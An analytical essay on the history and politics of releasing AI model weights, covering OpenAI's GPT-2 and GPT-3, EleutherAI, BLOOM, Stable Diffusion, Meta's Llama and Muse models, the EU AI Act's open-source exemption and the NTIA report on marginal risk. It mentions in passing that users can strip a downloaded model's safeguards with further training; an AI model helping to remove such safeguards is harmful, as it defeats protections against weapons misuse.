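Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that faking had never been easier and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

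Research during those nine months gave reasons for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could further train GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist or anarchist propaganda. In a Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI thought a detector of machine-written text might need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work, but its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output.

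OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model anyway, partly because it seemed to add little to the 774-million-parameter version already released. Readers gave the smaller version a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10 and the full one 6.91. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Two recent master's graduates had also recreated the software before OpenAI released it, according to a *Wired* report in beSpacific's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020).

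The finding about misuse was weaker because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers, and it conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

OpenAI probably delayed releasing GPT-2's full weights mainly out of caution about misuse. A commercial motive explains the delay poorly, because OpenAI had no product that GPT-2 could compete with, and it published the full weights four months after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because withholding the weights brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, but it could have had that attention without recruiting four universities and institutes to study the model. OpenAI didn't claim to be acting democratically, and although it asked other researchers for their views, it made each decision itself.

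Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" and says that it led OpenAI to discover "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing stronger systems step by step so that society can adapt. He is probably right about GPT-2, but the term covers two importantly different kinds of release. In 2019 the last step let anyone download the model, whereas from 2020 each step for OpenAI's main models widened access to a service that the company controlled. Altman also lists democratisation as OpenAI's first principle and says that AI laboratories shouldn't be the only ones making the key decisions about AI.

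### Microsoft's first billion

Less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. The cap was twice the multiple that Zilis had mentioned to Musk a year earlier. OpenAI said it would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to leave the question of how to pay investors until it had built safe AGI.

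In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Nadella said in Microsoft's announcement (2019) that "our ambition is to democratize AI" while keeping safety "front and center". OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, because building a product, the obvious alternative, "would mean changing our focus". Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology and would refuse if licensing went against its mission.

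In March 2018, after hearing of OpenAI's commercial plans, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that he couldn't imagine donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Testifying in 2026, he said he had only been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue those plans, according to GeekWire. The donor he had in mind, Reid Hoffman, later invested in OpenAI's for-profit company.

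By June 2019 Scott supported the deal. He told Nadella that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models. He and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, then asked the board to approve the investment, partly because Azure needed a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build. Hood wrote that the profit cap was bigger than nine out of ten listed companies, and she doubted that it would limit investors much or was especially altruistic. GeekWire reported that the investment also gave Microsoft an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI, because Microsoft had supplied 85% of the investors' capital.

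So Google's lead and Azure's growth were Microsoft's deciding reasons for the deal. Its executives may well have believed in wider access too, but Microsoft would have wanted the deal even if they hadn't.

### Selling GPT-3

Eleven months after saying that a product would change its focus, OpenAI launched one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and from 11 June 2020 developers could apply to use it through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model:

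1. Selling access would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and costly to run that few besides big companies could use them, so an API would make them more accessible to smaller organisations.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, but it couldn't adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

OpenAI openly gave money as its first reason for moving to paid access, and the circumstances fit that explanation. It had taken on investors who expected a return, and it had said publicly in 2019 that it would license technology to cover its costs. An exclusive licence to a model would have been worth little if anyone could download it.

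The second reason has some truth in it and comes closest to the cloud firms' idea of democratisation. A hospital or a small start-up couldn't have run GPT-3 on its own machines. But OpenAI could have published the weights and still sold a hosted service to those who needed one. Universities with big clusters, or competing cloud companies, could then have run the model too. The difficulty of running it is therefore a poor reason to offer only an API. When OpenAI (2024) explained the decision to the US government four years later, it quoted the first and third reasons but not the second.

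OpenAI did act on the third reason, its concern about misuse. It admitted only approved customers, reviewed each application before launch, and refused uses such as spam, harassment and radicalisation. In 2024 it reported that, with Microsoft's help, it had disrupted hackers working for foreign states who were using its newer models, which it couldn't have done if they had been running the weights themselves. The concern predated the business, going back to Sutskever's 2016 email to Musk.

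GPT-2 is the closest comparison. OpenAI also feared that it would be misused, but had no product to sell, and published the whole model within nine months. GPT-3 was much stronger, so OpenAI might have held it back longer for safety reasons alone. But the need for revenue was new in 2020, so it was probably the deciding reason for the move to paid access, with control of misuse a sincere supporting reason.

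### An exclusive licence for everyone

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that this would expand the company's AI platform "in a way that democratizes AI technology", and that he wanted the platform to be available to researchers, entrepreneurs, hobbyists and businesses. The exclusive licence was compatible with access for everyone only if access meant being a customer.

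OpenAI (2020) said that nothing would change for users of its API. That was accurate, but the API was still in private beta and had received tens of thousands of applications. GeekWire reported that only Microsoft would get the underlying code. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, said that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did not fault OpenAI for the deal, because he thought it had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported an objection from the community that Microsoft should open-source the code if it wanted to democratise AI. The Batch's *GPT-3 for All* reported that when Microsoft began offering GPT-3 through Azure, it offered it to selected customers.

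Of OpenAI's three reasons for the API, money best explains this licence. Controlling misuse is consistent with trusting one large partner, but doesn't explain why that partner should be exclusive. Nor does the difficulty of running the model, since Amazon and Google could have run it for their customers too. In February 2021, during talks over a further investment, Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", according to GeekWire. The companies closed that deal in March, for up to $2 billion, and didn't disclose it until January 2023. Calling the licence democratic served to legitimise it, since Microsoft had strong reasons to buy it whether or not anyone else gained access.

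### Researchers without the computers

Some researchers thought the balance of power was moving the other way. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences to find out which groups had gained ground in AI research after 2012. That year, deep learning, which trains large neural networks using a lot of data and computing power, unexpectedly began to outperform other methods. To separate the effect of deep learning from general publishing trends, Ahmed and Wahed used statistics to estimate how each group's participation would have developed without it.

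Large technology firms and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while universities ranked from 201 to 500 lost ground. Firms published more papers alone, and when they worked with academics, they mostly chose elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed blame a "compute divide", or unequal access to computing power, and support this with an analysis of what the different groups wrote about. That evidence is indirect, because firms also had more data and were hiring professors away, and either could produce a similar pattern. Papers are also a narrow measure, since a university that publishes less may still be using more AI. But barriers at the research frontier seem to have risen during the years the study covered, when cloud companies were promising to lower them.

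One response was to ask the government to provide academics with computing power and public data. In 2020 Fei-Fei Li, who had returned to Stanford from Google, and John Etchemendy, the university's former provost, campaigned for a national research cloud that would do this. Congress ordered a task force to plan it, and in January 2023 the task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, with contributions from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies. In 2025 it began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version. A bill to establish the resource in law failed in one Congress, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

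Like the cloud firms, the campaign held that researchers lack access to computers, but it proposed that the public should pay for them and set the terms. Critics, including the AI Now Institute, objected that a public programme would deepen dependence on the big cloud companies if it rented computers from them. The pilot only partly avoids this problem, because much of what it distributes is the companies' own services.

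EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord in July 2020, set out to build what OpenAI wouldn't publish. It released an open text collection for training, then language models of 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021 and 6 billion that June. One founder, Connor Leahy, had tried to replicate GPT-2 as a student in 2019 and decided against releasing the result after talking to OpenAI. He now argued for publishing, writing that safety researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and that an API doesn't provide them. He also argued that governments and rich companies could already train such models themselves, so secrecy mainly shut out people with little money.

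This argument is stronger for research than for misuse, since spammers and small-time fraudsters also have little money and couldn't have trained a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI's largest model in 2021 was less than 4% of GPT-3's size, so it tested the risk only at a modest level. EleutherAI's volunteers had the skill to build a larger model but not the computers. They had trained their existing models on chips that Google lent them free through a research programme.

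## Stability AI, BigScience and Meta make the case for downloadable models, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 two other groups obtained the computing power that EleutherAI's volunteers had lacked. BigScience, a consortium of more than 1,000 researchers, trained a language model on a French state supercomputer. Stability AI, a London start-up, trained an image generator on machines rented from Amazon. Both published their models' weights and presented this as a way to reduce a few companies' control of AI. From 2023 Meta made a similar argument for publishing its own models. The three had different incentives to publish. Meta's have since changed, so its later conduct helps show how far its argument depended on them.

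### BLOOM

BigScience released its BLOOM model in July 2022. It had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and worked in 46 languages. Chatham House, a London policy institute, presents BLOOM as a sign that AI need not become ever more centralised.

Of the three, BigScience came closest to democratising governance. Its members formed working groups, wrote an ethical charter and debated which texts to use. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) report in *Open (For Business)* that the training text came from 498 datasets and that the group filtered it partly by hand. The project had no investors expecting a return, although Hugging Face, the company that coordinated it, sells services for people who use open models. But the members were researchers who had chosen to join, so they governed themselves democratically without giving a vote to anyone else their model, BLOOM, might affect.

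BigScience's licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute BLOOM, even commercially, with some restrictions. People may not use the model to exploit children, spread falsehoods in order to harm others, interpret medical results or help police predict who will commit a crime. Anyone who redistributes a version must apply the same restrictions.

These terms mean that BLOOM isn't strictly open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024 that requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). BLOOM, the release with the most deliberation behind it, restricted how people could use it. That is roughly what one would expect, since a group that spends a year discussing harm will probably want to forbid some uses.

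Few of the people BigScience hoped to reach could run BLOOM themselves, because its weights take up about 350 gigabytes in their standard format, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Widder and colleagues note that BLOOM ran on Amazon's cloud despite its public funding.

### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion a few weeks later, under a licence closely related to BigScience's. Anyone with a good gaming computer could run it, so it did far more than BLOOM to widen both the use and the development of AI.

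This release led Seger and colleagues to object to the reasoning of Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, because one company had decided for everybody. Artists whose pictures were in the training data had no say, and neither did people whose faces users could now put into fake pornography.

Within about two months of first releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI tried and failed to control when the public got the next version. In October 2022 its partner Runway published version 1.5. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. Daniel Jeffries, Stability AI's chief information officer, explained that the company had been holding back because regulators and the public wanted more attention to security.

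A defender of the release could answer that a public consultation in the summer of 2022 would have been about something almost nobody had seen. People learnt what image generators could do by using them, and artists were suing Stability AI by January 2023. But they could only seek compensation or limits on future models, because the weights were already on other people's computers.

Stability AI hoped to give away models and earn money from related services, such as hosting and custom training. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, when the company was short of money. That July, it introduced a licence requiring businesses with annual revenue above $1 million to pay to use its newer models, though it continued to publish weights.

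### Meta's leak and Meta's licence

Meta began with gated access, which works only if every approved user keeps the model weights private. In February 2023 it offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, told Meta that it should have known LLaMA would spread.

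The leak turned out well for Meta. Developers who could never have paid to train such a model began adapting Meta's. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor", because it could put their improvements straight into its products.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta (2023) told investors that it had worked with Microsoft on the release, which allowed commercial use as well as research. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open" (Fortune, 2023).

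Two clauses in the licence limited this openness. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. This affected companies that were already that large, such as Google and Apple, but not start-ups that later passed the limit. The second clause barred anyone from using Llama 2's output to improve a different language model. Zuckerberg told investors that month that Meta should get some of the revenue if Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama through their clouds, though he didn't expect much in the near term.

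The first clause gives the model to everyone except the companies that need it least, so someone worried about concentrated power might write it. But more than 3 billion people a day were using Meta's apps, so one of the largest companies was setting terms for the others.

Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the Open Source Initiative said it was not. Critics call this sort of labelling "openwashing". *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as marketing a system as open in order to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers, while withholding what people would need to examine or reuse it properly. Meta did withhold some of this, since it published Llama 2's weights but said little about the training data. EleutherAI, by contrast, had released its GPT-Neo models with the dataset, the training details and a standard open-source licence.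 Whether Meta used the label to influence people is harder to establish. Its licence was public, and a developer who read it would know what it allowed, but a legislator who heard only "open source" might not.

### Why free models suited Meta

Advertising brought in $131.9 billion of the $133.0 billion that Meta's apps earned in 2023. Meta needed good models for those apps, so it would have paid to train them whether or not it published them. It could also publish them without giving away something it sold, which OpenAI could not do with its best model.

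Cheap models could also increase what Meta earned elsewhere. A shoe shop that advertises on Instagram and talks to customers on WhatsApp will sell more shoes if an AI agent can answer those customers, and it will then have more reason to pay Meta. If OpenAI and Google owned the only good models, they could charge for every answer and keep much of that gain, but a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge. Business strategists call this commoditising a complement, because a company benefits when the things people use alongside its product become cheap.

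Zuckerberg told investors much the same in April 2023. According to a transcript from Rev (2023), he said Meta was "playing a different game on the infrastructure" from Google, Microsoft and Amazon because "we're not selling a cloud computing service". He said it was "way better" for Meta if the industry standardised on Meta's basic tools, because the company would benefit from other people's improvements and lower costs. He added that Meta would not open everything, since its products had to offer something unique.

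He gave more detail on the February 2024 results call (Meta, 2024), saying that publishing would make the software safer and cheaper to run because outsiders would scrutinise and improve it. If other companies built on Meta's technology, Meta could more easily bring their innovations into its products. Publishing would also help with hiring, as it had for OpenAI in 2016, because researchers like to work on things that people will use widely. On the risk of helping competitors, he said that other open models would be available anyway, and that publishing "doesn't remove differentiation from our products much". Meta still had its users' data and its apps.

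By January 2025 Zuckerberg had added an argument about suppliers. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* quotes him as saying that as more people used Llama, chipmakers and developer platforms would be more likely to design for it and "drive down the costs of using it". He also wanted the global open standard to be American, and said so a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with a cheap and capable open model.

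Zuckerberg made the democratic case most fully in an open letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that open source would give more people access to AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also made a commercial case in the letter. Selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business model, he wrote, so publishing them didn't undercut its revenue as it would for closed developers. He complained of years of building products under Apple's rules for its phones and didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model.

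Meta therefore gave investors and the public overlapping reasons, which is more candid than OpenAI was about recruitment in 2015. The benefits Zuckerberg listed to investors in February 2024 did not include preventing concentrated power, but that proves little, because investors had asked what Meta would gain. More importantly, those benefits would have justified publishing Llama even if Zuckerberg had no interest in who held power over AI. They also imply that Meta should stop publishing when it has model access to sell or when publishing would mainly strengthen its competitors.

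### Meta's retreat

In January 2025 Zuckerberg expected Llama 4 to help make open models the most advanced and widely used that year. The model came out in April to mixed reviews and accusations that Meta had manipulated its test results. VentureBeat reported that the disappointment apparently led him to overhaul Meta's AI work that summer. He created a division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, to lead it.

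On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a note about "personal superintelligence", his idea of a highly capable AI for each individual. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that Zuckerberg cited the risks of advanced AI as the reason for this care. He had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities made it irresponsible. On the day of the note he gave investors a second reason, saying that some models had become too big for most people to use and that Meta was wrestling with whether sharing those mainly helped competitors.

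Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence division, in April 2026 but kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy and reported that the company's shares jumped 6%. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

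In July Meta signed a joint letter supporting open-weight models, which required little of it. The next month it published one, Muse Glimmer, a small model that could run on a personal computer and had a permissive licence. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg warned that if a few people, businesses or governments, or AI itself, controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he also wrote that most other laboratories were building AI for institutions, and that if those laboratories led, the balance of power would favour institutions over individuals.

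The essay defended distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zuckerberg called it important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had forbidden this in the Llama 2 licence, when other developers wanted to learn from its model, but relaxed the rule in 2024. By 2026 Meta had fallen behind other developers and stood to benefit more from distillation than they did.

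Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it published a version of Muse Spark under a new licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta had recently launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it wanted to keep proprietary.

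Safety doesn't explain this sequence very well. In April Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights, and in October it published the weights of a version with extra safety training, which it said met the thresholds in its risk framework. The delay may therefore have had a safety purpose, like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but Meta had published its leading Llama models without first keeping them closed for months. The doubters' theory from 2024, that Meta published its models only because it was behind, needs amending too. In July 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding measure, according to Fortune (2026), so by that theory Meta should have kept publishing its models.

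Competition better explains Meta's releases. Meta now keeps its strongest model for itself and publishes a slightly weaker one, which can still hold down the price of its rivals' models and keep developers using its tools. Meta also offers developers an API for its models on its website. The more it earns from that API, the more it could lose by giving weights away.

Commercial advantage was therefore probably the deciding reason Meta published Llama, as Zuckerberg more or less told investors, and the deciding reason it closed Muse Spark. His concern about concentrated power may be sincere, and it is fair to call it a supporting reason because it could help explain why Meta resumed publishing large models. But that concern didn't keep Meta's best model open once closing it served the company's interests.

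### Whether openness loosens concentration

Meta's mixed motives matter more if publishing models doesn't by itself spread power, as Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in the *Nature* article *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that open systems let people inspect, reuse and extend them, and that the most open ones allow some outside oversight. But they argue that a model is only one part of what it takes to build and run AI, and that a few companies hold most of the rest. Their 2023 working paper gives more detail.

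Anyone can download large collections of web text, but turning them into good training material takes much skilled work, and companies increasingly keep their mixtures of training data secret. Open data can also harm the people it comes from. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, has written that many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so giving away their data would let others colonise them digitally. It shares its data under a licence based on guardianship. Chatham House cites the same organisation as a success for open source, because it builds its own language tools with open technology. Both accounts are right, because Te Hiku uses other people's open tools while keeping control of its own community's data.

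Before release, companies pay people to label data, compare a model's answers and read disturbing material so that the model learns to avoid it. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya for this through a contractor, at low wages. The total cost is still high, and publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone else the money to pay for this work.

Widder and colleagues think PyTorch benefits Meta much as TensorFlow benefits Google, because researchers who learn it produce models that fit easily into Meta's systems. In 2023, three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta, and the fourth had previously worked there.

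Their strongest point is about computing power. Few organisations can afford the chips to train a leading model from scratch, and serving a finished one to many users is also expensive. Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on LLaMA, was efficient enough to run on a laptop, but the researchers took down their public version because of its cost and its tendency to make things up.

Most independent developers therefore adapt models that large companies have trained. Widder and colleagues call the results "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The original developer has already decided what data to use and how the model should behave, and later users can only partly change those choices.

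Running costs have become a less serious obstacle for individuals since 2023. Meta says Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Few laboratories could run BLOOM, which was less than a quarter of that size. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through their own APIs on the day of its release, so customers could choose between hosts, but neither development helps anyone train the next such model.

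Widder and colleagues go further and claim that talk of openness often makes concentration worse, relying mainly on the history of software. IBM invested $1 billion in the free operating system Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google released Android openly and attracted many app developers, but Britain's competition regulator found that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly in mobile operating systems. Android supports their claim well, but Linux is a weaker example because IBM's investment, though self-interested, strengthened a free alternative to a dominant company's product.

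Meta's record doesn't fit the bolder claim either. It published some of the most prominent open models of 2023 and 2024, then struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cloud companies are more likely to have gained, since they can rent computers to people running any model.

Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) largely accepts the diagnosis. The European think tank had argued since 2020 that openness can both challenge concentrated power and enable it. But the paper draws a different conclusion, that any alternative to the large companies' AI must still be open. It wants governments to pay for public computing, and it cites a petition for a publicly funded and democratically governed European research facility. It would also manage training data as a commons, with rules that protect the people who made the material and require those who use it to give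 something back. BLOOM supports the case for public computing, because a public supercomputer let a non-commercial group match GPT-3's size two years after OpenAI. But the public money paid for one model and left nobody with the means to keep producing them.

Chatham House puts more weight on competition. It calls the concentration of power a fundamental risk that safety arguments for closed models leave out, and thinks reducing that risk should be a goal in itself, comparable to antitrust policy. Adapting a model costs much less than creating one, so published weights let smaller companies enter the market even if they could never train a model themselves.

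The same reasoning supports partial openness. A hospital that wants to summarise its records with a model on its own machines needs the weights and a suitable licence, but not the training data or a thousand chips. A researcher investigating whether the model memorised private information needs the data, and a company hoping to replace Meta needs the chips. Llama's weights gave such a hospital some independence from the developers of closed models. The charge of "openwashing" is fair only when a company also claims the other benefits of openness.

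Misleading use of the label "open" is a serious charge when laws depend on that label. Widder and colleagues say they wrote their paper because many of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the large technology companies it was supposed to challenge.

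## How lawmakers weighed open release, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers differed in how much importance they gave the democratic argument for open models, which is that they widen access and limit the power of a few companies. The European Union wrote an open-source exemption into its AI Act. The US government considered restricting published model weights but decided to monitor them instead. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which opponents said would crush open source, and the governor vetoed it.

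### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for risky uses such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT showed how many things a single model could do, the European Parliament also wanted duties for the makers of general-purpose models. By autumn 2023, Parliament's negotiators and the member states were moving towards a scheme that put more duties on more powerful models.

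In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper seen by Reuters, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They wanted no sanctions at first. They also disliked an earlier idea to bind only the largest providers, most of them American, because they feared that people would then trust smaller European providers less, The Decoder reported.

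None of these reported reasons is about spreading power, and the proposal would have spared closed models as much as open ones. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from their own AI companies. The main ones were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral, a Paris start-up that published its models' weights and was valued by French politicians as a home-grown supplier. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators agreed the Act, Mistral launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It sold access through its own API and Microsoft's cloud while continuing to publish smaller models. Mistral may well have believed in openness, but it had wanted light rules for closed models too.

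The three governments lost the main point. The final Act has binding duties and fines, and the code of conduct they wanted survives only as one way for a provider to show that it complies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for respecting copyright;
- publish a summary of the training content;
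- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of open-source models don't have to produce the documentation or appoint a representative. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, and can argue when it does so that the model poses no such risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, the strongest open-weight model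 when it came out in July 2024, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

So the exemption stops at about the point where open models start to compete with the leading closed ones. Anyone who values open models mainly as a check on the leading companies gets little from it. It does more for universities and small companies, which may never threaten the leading companies but would find the paperwork a burden. There is good reason for this limit, because a more capable model is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. The Act also doesn't forbid publishing a model above the line.

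The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define open source in more detail. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. A licence that allows only research fails this test, and so does one that, like Meta's Llama 2 licence, requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users. Stability AI's later licence, which charges businesses above a revenue limit, also fails because the Commission treats free use for some and paid use for others as a way of making money from the model.

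The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, so BLOOM's licence might qualify even though it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Commission is more lenient than the Initiative on safety restrictions but strict on commercial ones, which makes sense if the concern is that a company will call its model open while controlling who can compete with it. Widder and colleagues feared that large companies would use the label to avoid regulation. Meta would have trouble doing so under these rules, since its licence doesn't meet the Commission's criteria and its largest models exceed the compute threshold for the exemption.

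The guidelines also limit the duties of people who adapt models. Someone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) normally takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few modifications come close to that threshold, and when one exceeds it, the duties cover only the modification.

In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justified the exemption partly as industrial policy, since open models help research and economic growth. They also justified it as a way to avoid asking for information that was already public, since publishing a model's weights and design makes it fairly transparent. The exemption democratises development a little, but neither reason is about who holds power.

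### The American report and marginal risk

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The request covered what the order called dual-use foundation models, which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems, or could escape human control. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the request and received 332 comments.

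Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights, since some courts have protected open-source software as speech. Others stressed that outsiders need access to find discrimination in models.

In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), "democratization" means wider use and development. Researchers get access to advanced technology, and entrepreneurs and artists can start without paying for a closed model. In the summary, NTIA also claims that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". Its chapter on competition is much more cautious. There NTIA judged that open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because so few organisations can afford to train them. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on chips in 2024, more than twice the six-year budget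 proposed for the national research resource. NTIA expected the gains among businesses that build products on top of models, and it warned that published weights could create a false impression of competition.

To decide whether to restrict open weights, NTIA asked how much risk publishing them would add. It counted a danger only if the answer to each of these questions was yes:

1. Is the danger greater when anyone can download the model than when people use it through a company's service?
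2. Is it greater than the danger from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models?
3. Would a future model add to the danger from the models people have already downloaded?

The last question is there because regulators can't take back weights that are already public. Mistral had shown this in December 2023 by releasing its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

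Publishing weights plausibly increases the danger of biological weapons, because users can remove a model's safeguards with a little more training, and the developer can't see them do it. But NTIA found that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help than people could already find online, so open models did not add to the danger from other technology. NTIA thought that might change with models that reasoned better or had trained on specialised biological data.

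NTIA concluded that open models had increased the danger of AI-generated sexual images of children beyond what closed models and older tools allowed, partly because the quantity of images could overwhelm the police and online platforms. But people were making these images with small models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters and was already on many computers. Restricting new models with tens of billions of parameters would not have reduced this harm, which was the best documented in the report.

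The effect of open models on cyberattacks was unclear. NTIA thought the models might help attackers most with phishing in the near term, but attackers already had many free tools, and defenders could use the same models to find weaknesses first.

Judging open models by their marginal risk keeps lawmakers from blaming them for things people could do anyway, and most commenters accepted this approach. Its weakness is that it compares each new model with those already published. Suppose five models come out in turn and each makes an attack slightly easier than the last. A regulator who checks them one at a time would approve them all because none adds much risk by itself, even though the fifth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. NTIA did say that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another, but its test gives a regulator little reason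 to stop the series.

Proof that a model is too dangerous to publish may also appear only after people have it, because most researchers study models that developers have already released. NTIA therefore proposed using the strongest closed models as an early warning. If open models reach the same abilities months or years later, the government can test the closed ones and act in the interval, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". This works only if the government can examine closed models properly, so NTIA also recommended audits, compulsory if necessary.

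NTIA advised against restricting weights for the time being because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Banning publication would also have cut off the research that could settle the question. If other countries kept publishing models, an American ban would leave much of the risk in place while sending investment abroad. NTIA preferred monitoring, although this had drawbacks, including burdens on small companies. It admitted that the government still had to build the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The 2026 proposals to restrict Chinese open models came from a different concern.

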